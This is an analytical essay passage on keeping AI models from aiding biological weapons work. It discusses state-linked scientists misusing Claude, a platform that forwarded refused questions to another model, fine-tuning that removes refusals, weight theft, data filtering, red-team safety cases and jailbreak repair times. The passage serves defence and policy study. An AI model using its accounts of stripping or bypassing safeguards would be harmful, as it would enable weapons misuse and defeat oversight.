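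Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments on viruses, replies in *Anthropic Park 2* that conscientious researchers doing basic science don't hide who they are. The concealment deserves attention, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests, because any scientist in a blocked country has to conceal something to use Claude. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, since a regional block gives researchers no reason to be vague about what they are studying, but a government may want secrecy for commercial or defensive reasons.

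Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Wain-Hobson quotes, would need much more context to judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme. He would look at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outsiders can't make these checks because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, saying that identifying the people could expose them to harm.

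It is also uncertain how much Claude helped. The retired virologist Marc Eloit saw no example in the report that would have been impossible without AI, although he thought AI made the methods available to more people. Whether the work would have been impossible without AI may be the wrong test for trained scientists, who benefit even if a model only saves them time.

### Whether credentials identify the dangerous expert

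Anthropic concludes from these cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such a programme would probably have rejected all five scientists if they had applied openly, but only because of where they worked. They seem to have been well qualified, and several had state support. A company that checked only whether its customers were real biologists would keep out beginners but admit the experts who need the least help to cause serious harm.

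Asking experts about their intentions can fail because they may lie or be honestly mistaken. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, and could have sincerely said so to anyone who vetted them.

Vetting therefore has to cover the institution, including who funds and controls it, which is close to what Koblentz wanted to know. Such vetting is more likely to work against a foreign military institute than against one employee of an approved company who has decided to kill people. The remaining safeguard against that employee is monitoring, which is especially hard to apply to exempt scientists because they work on sensitive subjects all day. A detector that looks for those subjects would flag nearly everything they do.

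A company can also act on what it finds only in limited ways. It can close accounts and inform the authorities, but it can't inspect a laboratory. The physician Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against such use. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Without common rules, scientists whom one company turns away can try another. The platform in the first case did this automatically by sending a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

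## Stolen, published and retrained models

Filters, account checks and monitoring run on computers that the developer or one of its partners controls, so they don't apply to someone who runs their own copy of the weights. The developer has no account to close and may not know that the copy exists.

Refusal training does remain in a stolen or published model, because it changes the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them again. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a new task. Fine-tuning can also reverse refusal training, which doesn't remove the model's dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of examples can be enough to do this, and that people who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes sometimes weaken its refusals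 by accident. In 2026 RAND tested several open-weight models and found them about as capable as leading closed ones, with safeguards that were trivial and cheap to remove.

The largest models need expensive hardware and skilled engineers, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them. But if a single such group alters a model and publishes it, people who could not have altered it themselves can download it.

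### How hard the weights are to steal

A developer's weights can be stolen or leaked even if it never publishes them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. By then, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. The report defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

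| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations | 4 |
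| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

Karnofsky's example commitment requires that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain a model's weights, which corresponds roughly to SL3. A company that also wants to keep the model from state weapons programmes needs SL4 or SL5. *Security*, an undated FAR.AI talk, estimates that most leading developers have just finished SL2 and are moving towards SL3. Companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is hard to check. If it is right, most leading developers would have trouble meeting even Karnofsky's requirement.

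RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". A company at that level would keep the weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection. It would supervise everyone who came near the weights and protect them as strictly as top-secret government information. It would also make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. The copies that serve customers are the hardest to protect, because a company earns money by connecting them to the internet. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for new hardware and expected that companies would need help from the national security community.

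The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company that took every measure on RAND's list therefore could not be sure its models were safe from theft.

### Progress towards SL5 since 2024

RAND's statement is more than two years old, but people who work on the problem still treat SL5 as a goal. Anthropic (2026) quoted the statement in February as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their task force, which includes security staff from AI companies, wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years.

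One proposed measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the room where a model's weights are stored. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so such a limit would slow a thief who had got past every other safeguard. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 230 days. The experts in RAND's study disagreed about whether such limits would work and whether they would obstruct legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their version might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

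They also leave open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes the firmer view that only governments have the powers SL5 requires. It adds that companies have too little reason to pay for this protection, because much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Some of those behind the 2024 RAND report have since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in an essay for the American think tank IFP.

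Secure buildings and specialised chips take years to plan and build, so a company that starts only when a test shows its model is dangerous will be years late. Guarding the weights also doesn't stop a rival from building a similar model with the same methods. RAND later extended its security levels to cover these methods, which are much harder to contain because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

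### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer that can't be sure of preventing theft of its model's weights can try to make them less dangerous if stolen. The most promising way is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Experiments since 2024 have partly eased Karnofsky's worries that developers would miss some of this material or make the model worse at ordinary biology.

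In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to keep documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

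The researchers then asked the models questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could have scored 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

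The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training, and the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, a step being one round of adjustments to the weights. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two processors, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the price of some attacks of this kind at tens of dollars. A group with enough money for a laboratory can afford to continue the training for much longer than the researchers did.

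How much useful biology the models lost is less clear than the headline result suggests. The researchers tested the models on school and college biology but excluded virology and medical genomics from this check because those subjects overlapped too much with the questions about weapons. Those are the subjects where a vaccine researcher would probably first notice the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, so a developer may have to remove a lot of useful biology to be confident the dangerous part is gone.

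More precise filters could do less damage to a model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens suppressed medical knowledge as well as removing documents did, and it preserved more of the models' other abilities. In their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power.

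The effect was stronger in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a second study that found the same trend in language models of up to five billion parameters. This trend is encouraging, but leading models are far larger. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the open-weight framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, has published a trillion-parameter model, about 145 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

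Filtering fails when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific papers and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question. The filtered models did well because they could read answers they had never learned. The researchers point out that such a model may add little, since a person who can find the paper can read it too. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a model that can combine fifty papers or explain why an experiment failed.

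A developer that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness. It could offer everyone a filtered model and give approved scientists a database of the missing material, instead of building two models.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

A developer that has already trained a model can try to remove dangerous knowledge from it, which researchers call unlearning. This costs much less than training a new model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading unlearning method called circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that dangerous subjects, but not others, disrupt its internal processing. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods worked about equally well. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking often prevented the model from answering a question even when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. That would stop some attackers, but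 it would also frustrate a biologist who wanted help with a published paper.

Even fine-tuning on harmless text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it didn't restore the knowledge that the filtered models lacked. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to obscure knowledge instead of removing it, and that as few as ten training examples have undone leading methods. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They also trained their models on false biology, which didn't help and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

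### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers have instead tried to make models resist retraining by simulating attempts to restore the dangerous ability during training, and adjusting the model until they fail. One such method, TAR, withstands hundreds of steps of further training, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. In earlier tests it had resisted retraining poorly, made the models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They tested a related method that adds simulated attacks to circuit breaking, and it did about as well overall as circuit breaking alone.

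Claims about these defences are hard to compare because researchers have tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in a RAND interview that it is unclear whether tamper-resistant safeguards will ever be achievable.

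The forum post argues that tamper resistance mostly makes attacks take more effort, and that AI systems which can do engineering work will reduce that effort again. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises a similar concern that general AI systems may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out of specialised biological software. A defence that requires rare expertise to defeat may therefore get weaker as models improve, even if nobody finds a new flaw in it.

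Most developers don't report whether their protections survive retraining. *Open Technical Problems* identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer published results from such tests done before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's main proposed testing standards, and most met none.

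### How long one company's safeguards can hold

Even perfect safeguards on one company's model would matter less once a published model could do the same things. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. By February 2026, *TamperBench* put the best open-weight models only several months behind. Both estimates cover general capabilities, so the gap in biology could be wider or narrower.

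In the invented example from the first section, ten people a year would each have a chance of success ten percentage points higher without safeguards, adding 10 × 0.1 = 1 attack a year. Suppose a published model catches up with the company's model after four months and is just as useful to attackers. The company's safeguards would then prevent 95% of these attacks for the first four months and none afterwards, or about 32% of the first year's total (0.95 × 4/12). Perfect safeguards would raise this only to 33%, while doubling the gap to eight months would raise it to 63%.

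The calculation assumes that the published model is as easy to use as a chatbot. It isn't, and some beginners would never get it running. Guerra also stresses that getting information out of a model is one small step in a long process. But Karnofsky's attacker has six months to spend, and someone that patient could wait for the published model. The delay still helps, because laboratories and suppliers can use it to strengthen their own defences, though they can't do very much in four months.

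At some point in 2027, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic placed at CB-1. This assumes that biology follows the general pattern and that the new model's developer neither filters the training data nor withholds the weights.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

A developer can't take back a published model. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower tested ability than a closed one, because users can get more out of it than the developer's tests show. They still begin with the benefits of open-weight models, perhaps because one of the two organisations behind the framework publishes models itself. But the benefits are real. Outside researchers can study how a published model works internally, which they can't do through a chat window. A hospital could run one without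 sending patient data to another company. People can adapt one to languages that large developers neglect, and fewer people depend on a handful of firms.

Nobody has a good estimate of what open-weight models are worth. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds few studies of their economic effects and infers their possible value from estimates for other kinds of openness, such as one that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. Even a reliable total would not settle whether to publish a particular model, because many of the benefits would remain if the developer could instead publish a filtered version or give vetted researchers access to the full one.

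Karnofsky points out in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a risk may justify better safeguards without justifying a ban on publication. This is because the two measures have very different costs. Suppose a model would add $5 billion a year in expected damage if nobody restricted it. A filter that prevents most of this for $100 million is clearly worth having. But if the only way to prevent the damage is to withhold the weights, and publishing them would bring $20 billion a year in benefits, on these numbers the developer should publish.

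Developers can also argue that a new model adds little risk when similar help is already available. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for a single release, but warn that small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher.

They recommend publishing in stages. With GLM-5.3, vetted security partners tested the model first, then a wider group could use it online, and the weights became public only after the safety evaluations were complete. This lets testers look for dangerous abilities while the developer still controls the model, but it reduces the risk only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights.

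## Arguing that the remaining risk is low enough

Even if a company keeps its best model's weights private and its safeguards running, some dangerous help will still get through. Before it releases the model, the company has to decide whether that amount is tolerable, and red-team results alone don't settle this. If experts need forty hours to get past a filter, most would-be attackers might give up, or the forty hours might be only a small delay in a year-long project. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that linking red-team results to overall risk needs more research.

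*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way a hypothetical developer could argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Half of its six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The safety case is meant to show that a model with safeguards adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm a year, measured in deaths or money. It concerns novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, and it defines novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

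### From hours of effort to a level of risk

The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Members of a red team then try to get answers from the protected model. For each member, the developer plots how many requests they have gotten answered after a given amount of time. An answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.

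The test should be at least as easy as a real attack. The red-team testers may therefore take the requests in any order, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on a novice's budget. The developer tells the testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds the time a novice would need to get a new one, because actual bans would waste the testers' time. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. Clymer and colleagues also want the testers' pay to depend on success. The testers shouldn't own shares in the company, because they would profit from failing.

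The developer also needs a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the model and another for a world where anyone can use it without safeguards. Finally, they estimate how long people are willing to keep trying.

The red team's results then stretch the unprotected curve. Suppose a novice needs six months with the unprotected model to reach a 2% chance of success, and would need another six months to get past the safeguards. With the safeguards in place, the novice reaches 2% only after twelve months, and many people will have given up by then. The yearly risk is

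R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how many people stop at each point. The integral is just the average chance of success over everyone who tries. To find what the model adds, the developer calculates R with the protected model and subtracts R with no model at all.

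### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Each year 100 people try, and most of them soon stop.

| When they stop | People a year | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| After six months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| After twelve months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.13** | **1.16** | **0.29** |

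The last figure, for instance, is 30 × 0.003 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.29. The unprotected model adds 1.03 successes a year to the 0.13 that would happen anyway, and the protected model adds 0.16. The safeguards therefore remove about 84% of the added risk, but the remaining 0.16 is still one additional success about every six years. If each does $100 billion of damage, the protected model adds $16 billion of expected damage a year.

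The ten people who persist for a whole year account for 0.20 of the 0.29. If ten of those who now stop after a month also persisted for the year, the protected model would add 0.26 successes a year instead of 0.16. The result thus depends heavily on the few most patient people, and experts probably know least about them.

History provides only a weak check on such numbers. Even without an AI model, the example has about one success every eight years, which is far more than history shows if success means a catastrophe. A realistic baseline would be much lower, but these events are too rare to show exactly how much lower.

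### How fast a developer must repair a failure

Safeguards that work at release may stop working later, because far more people can then look for weaknesses and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer continue red-teaming while the model is available. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to bring it down by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

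They tested this rule in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk doesn't jump at once, because people need time to use the help. With the settings they chose, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that acted within one month would have been in time. They call the one-month period arbitrary and say a different period may suit a different threat.

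In the worked example, a year without working safeguards would add 1.16 − 0.29 = 0.87 successes. If each month adds a twelfth of that, a one-month failure adds 0.07, which raises the model's total contribution that year from 0.16 to 0.23. A six-month failure adds 0.44, which raises the total to about 0.60. A company that had promised to stay below 0.25 would narrowly keep its promise if it repaired the safeguards within a month, and would clearly break it if the repair took six.

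This assumes that people benefit from the model in proportion to the time they have with it. But someone might save enough answers in one evening to work from for the rest of the year. By the figures above, at any moment about 30 people are in the middle of an attempt, and another eight start in an average month. If each of them got the full benefit of the unprotected model from a single session, a one-month failure would add 0.63 successes instead of 0.07. A one-day failure could add almost as many (0.56) if everyone heard about it in time. These are upper limits, since people near the end of an attempt would get the help too late to use all of it, but a fast repair still helps much less if novices don't need to keep coming back.

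The hypothetical developer also updates its model and filters against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. Anthropic's own repairs have been much slower.

### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk calculation and acknowledge that some are false. A developer can compensate by choosing cautious numbers, but it has to know whether each assumption might overstate or understate the risk.

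These estimates assume a fixed number of attempts, but a model might also tempt people who would never have tried without it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra lists motivation among the ways a model could matter and says this kind of help is difficult to assess. If the protected model in the example drew in fifty more people with the same patience as the rest, they would add about 0.3 successes a year, nearly twice the original estimate. The simulation also keeps the number and timing of attempts the same after a jailbreak appears, although a widely reported jailbreak might attract more people or prompt those who had been waiting to make their attempts.

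The calculation treats attempts as independent, but a group that succeeds could publish its method and improve everyone else's chances. The calculation also assumes that a successful attack does the same damage whether or not the attacker had a model. This may be roughly right for known weapons, but it would be badly wrong if the model helped someone make a more destructive one.

Another assumption is that novices ask a protected model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one. They would probably adapt. A person who finds that one model blocks a subject can take those questions to a less protected model and use the better one for everything else. The time the red team needed to get all the answers would then overstate how much the safeguards would slow a novice. A further assumption is that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from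 extra ones, which excludes anyone who collects a year's worth of answers in one evening.

The red team's results are the best-measured part of the argument, but even these need some extrapolation. Paid specialists are surely better at finding jailbreaks than the average novice, but there are many more people outside the company than on its red team, and only one of them has to find a jailbreak and share it. The test requests may also miss some routes to a weapon, especially if there are many. For threats that take only days, the authors doubt that any developer could respond fast enough and leave the problem open.

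The safety case calculates risk only for novices following one particular route, relying on expert judgement that the model adds no serious risk elsewhere. None of the five scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 report would count as a novice. The safety case also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards, which is hard to claim if a state could steal the company's model weights.

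Several other steps, including the numbers in the time-cost curves, also rest only on expert judgement. A developer can spend thousands of hours measuring how well its filter works and then multiply the result by a guess about how many people will try. Developers could make every guess pessimistic to compensate, but Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too cautious will "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They think an uncertain calculation is generally more helpful than none. This seems right, if only because a critic who thinks twenty people will persist for a year can put that figure into the calculation and see how the result changes, but can't test a company's bare statement that the risk is low in the same way.

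### Anthropic's argument in 2025

In practice, companies have mostly made this argument qualitatively. Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, to which it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Its policy required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and the company had to explain why it thought they were.

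Experts told Anthropic that making one of these weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, that attempts often fail, and that people often get stuck at one or more steps. Anthropic reasons that a model would therefore help mainly by giving repeated advice over a long time, so an attacker would need a jailbreak that keeps working. It argues that its classifiers make such jailbreaks much harder to find. If someone finds one anyway, the company expects to learn of it through its bounty programme or its monitoring, and to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks.

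Anthropic then matches each of its measures to a requirement in its policy and concludes that it has met the standard. This is good evidence that the company did what it promised, but weaker evidence about the size of the remaining risk, because the argument does not depend on how many people might try or how likely they are to succeed. The company published a fuller case for the safeguards in a separate document.

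By that document's estimate, a public jailbreak would work on at most one day in every five to ten. In the worked example, if the safeguards are useless on 10% to 20% of days and each day counts equally, the failures add between 0.09 and 0.17 successes a year. At the upper end, this doubles what the protected model adds. Whether the safeguards would still count as robust depends on the threshold, and Anthropic had not set a numerical one.

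Another gap was that the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the capability threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also sensibly withheld details of the threats it had in mind to avoid encouraging misuse, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether it left out an easier route.

### Anthropic's argument in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic had nine months of experience to draw on. In that month's Risk Report, it lists eight ways someone might get lasting help from its models and argues that each is unlikely or rare. One of the eight is redacted.

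Anthropic thinks an attacker would most likely use a universal jailbreak that anyone can find on the internet, but it knew of none that worked on its classifiers. An attacker could also find one without help, but extensive red-teaming had turned up only a limited number. Many of those exploited overlapping weaknesses, so one repair may also stop jailbreaks nobody has found yet. Buying a jailbreak would be difficult too, because the seller would have to find customers who wouldn't report it to Anthropic for the bounty, and the attacker would risk being noticed. Stealing the weights would be very hard for most attackers, though the company excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed groups from this claim. A thief who wanted to offer the stolen model to others would also have to keep Anthropic from finding out and shutting it down. The company thinks someone is unlikely to get significant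 help by asking only harmless-looking questions, because it designed the classifiers with this in mind.

This is a more complete argument than the one from 2025, because it starts from what an attacker might do rather than from what the policy requires. But several unlikely routes can add up to a noticeable risk. If each of eight routes had an independent 2% chance of working for a given attacker, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one would work (1 − 0.98⁸).

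The argument depends most on the belief that novices need help for weeks or months. If that is wrong, Anthropic says it would be less confident, but that its safeguards would still reduce the risk meaningfully. Its reasons are that the classifiers are meant to block short requests as well as long projects, and that most known jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. The second reason is rather weak, because it comes from what the company calls limited testing, and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks made the answers only slightly worse.

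Anthropic also acknowledges that its tests reveal little about the time-cost curve. Claude does well on individual tasks, but the company finds it hard to say how much this would help someone with a project lasting months. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much practical experience matters. Its tests also have to use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

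It concludes from this that the marginal and the absolute risk are both "very low but not negligible". The claim about absolute risk might be true if every developer were as careful as Anthropic, but other developers' safeguards are often much weaker. Anthropic also gives no number, so two readers can agree with the phrase while one imagines an attack every thousand years and the other every fifty.

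Anthropic also defends the remaining risk by arguing that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing to develop leading models helps it do useful things, such as making safety practices more practical and informing the world about AI. This argument could justify a risk that is not especially low, but it depends on how useful the company is to society, which the company is poorly placed to judge.

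Its February rating covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which it thought might have reached the threshold for known weapons. A more capable model, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, poses more risk without safeguards, so the same safeguards would leave more risk.

### Barriers outside the model

These arguments all fail if the safeguards are the only obstacle and the attacker is strong enough. Guerra told RAND that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but won't, by themselves, slow down a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Other barriers can reduce the risk, in Clymer and colleagues' terms, by lowering either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. Deterrence can also lower the number of attempts.

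In August, RAND (2026) proposed a strategy of nine such measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. One expands screening of orders and customers for materials that could go into a biological weapon. Two are for detection, by monitoring how people use models in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The remaining three are giving early warning of an outbreak, finding out who caused it, and responding rapidly. The interviewer in a RAND (2026) podcast notes that the strategy concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, so it may not be the best plan for smaller attacks.

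The measures suit different attackers. An individual with little money or training may fail if he can't get the information or the materials. A state can usually get both, but RAND expects it may be easier to discourage a state by raising the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught.

#### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If such screening stopped half of the people in the worked example who would otherwise have succeeded, whatever help they had, all three totals would halve, and the protected model would add 0.08 successes a year instead of 0.16.

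Screening is even more useful when a model's own safeguards are gone. If someone steals or publishes the weights, the model in the example adds 1.03 successes a year, and the developer can do almost nothing about it. Screening would still reduce this to about 0.52, because a supplier can refuse an order without knowing which model the customer used.

But a model may also help people get around the screening, which Guerra lists as a separate risk. Suppose screening stops half of those who work without a model but only a quarter of those who have an unprotected one. The unprotected model then still adds about 0.8 successes a year. A developer therefore can't simply multiply the protection from its filter by the protection from screening, as if the two were independent.

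Screening has other weaknesses. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that fixed lists of dangerous sequences won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it considers such design well beyond current AI systems. Attackers can also look for a supplier that doesn't screen, much as they can look for the least protected model. RAND finds that several of its nine measures become less effective if the United States acts alone.

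The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have signed an open letter urging the US government to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Congress had not passed such a law by the end of October 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that British ministers were considering new legislation on making synthetic DNA. Better screening is a good idea, though it would also be very convenient for AI companies, since it lowers the risk from their models and others bear most of the cost.

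#### Detection and response

Someone planning an attack might question several AI models, ask several DNA suppliers for quotes and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see only ambiguous signs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's argument that these signs form a recognisable pattern only when combined, which requires a shared system that no single organisation can provide.

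This could reduce the false alarms that make monitoring difficult. In the earlier example, a detector flagged about 10 malicious conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose each conversation comes from a different user, and DNA suppliers independently flag half of the malicious users and one in 1,000 of the others. Matching the two lists would leave 5 malicious users and 10 harmless ones, few enough to investigate each one properly. In practice, many more harmless users would appear on both lists, because virologists both ask about viruses and order DNA. Companies would also have to share information about thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

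If an attack happens anyway, early detection and fast treatment can limit the damage. Halving the damage from each attack would halve the expected damage from every attacker in the example, including those who never used a model. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND also treats this preparation as a deterrent. An attacker who expects a quick response has less to gain, although this may not deter someone who would be satisfied with fewer deaths.

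Outside defences also have drawbacks. RAND wants to protect some of the biological tools and data that anyone can now use, but Axios points out that this could slow scientific progress. Guerra suggests tiers of access, so that vetted scientists can still use the most sensitive data. Universities and public databases would then face the same difficulties as AI companies in deciding whom to trust.

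#### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes as an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money. Its first tasks are to detect emerging biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, mostly as computing, credits for using their models, access to restricted models and technical support. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government announced separate funding for countermeasures against pathogens.

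The lab could eventually reduce the damage from any outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. But a developer that releases a model this year can't lower its risk estimate by counting on a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. RAND warns that some of its proposed measures will take years to build and test, and that if work waits until the danger is undeniable, protections will lag behind what AI can do. Until those measures are in place, the estimates in a safety case have to account for suppliers that don't screen and outbreaks that health authorities would notice late.

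## Deciding whether a model has the dangerous capability

Developers have promised stricter safeguards only for models that reach a capability threshold, so someone has to decide whether each new model has reached it. If the developer wrongly decides that a model falls short, the commitment doesn't take effect and the developer releases the model with weaker safeguards. If it makes the opposite mistake, the stricter safeguards needlessly deny biologists useful help.

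Researchers can't safely test this capability directly, because they would have to let a few hundred novices try to make a weapon and count how many succeed. Instead, they test something safer and then debate what the result implies.

### Question-and-answer tests

The cheapest tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* puts them at about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests are quick, and Epoch AI points out that no other kind of evaluation allows easy numerical comparison between companies and over time.

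A model that scores low on such a test is unlikely to guide a beginner through laboratory problems, but a high score is much harder to interpret. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers how to solve problems that come up in laboratory work, and human experts score about 22% on it. According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored almost 40%, yet the company had decided that this model did not need stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%. Once every recent model beats the experts, the test can still measure improvement but can't identify which models are dangerous.

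### Plans written on paper

Anthropic has also run trials that resemble the feared misuse more closely, which it describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans.

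The internet group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times the internet group's, and Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times. But the 63% has a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0 even if the internet group's score were exact. The trial therefore could not establish whether the model had reached the threshold. All the participants with Opus 4 made critical errors, although substantially fewer than the internet group.

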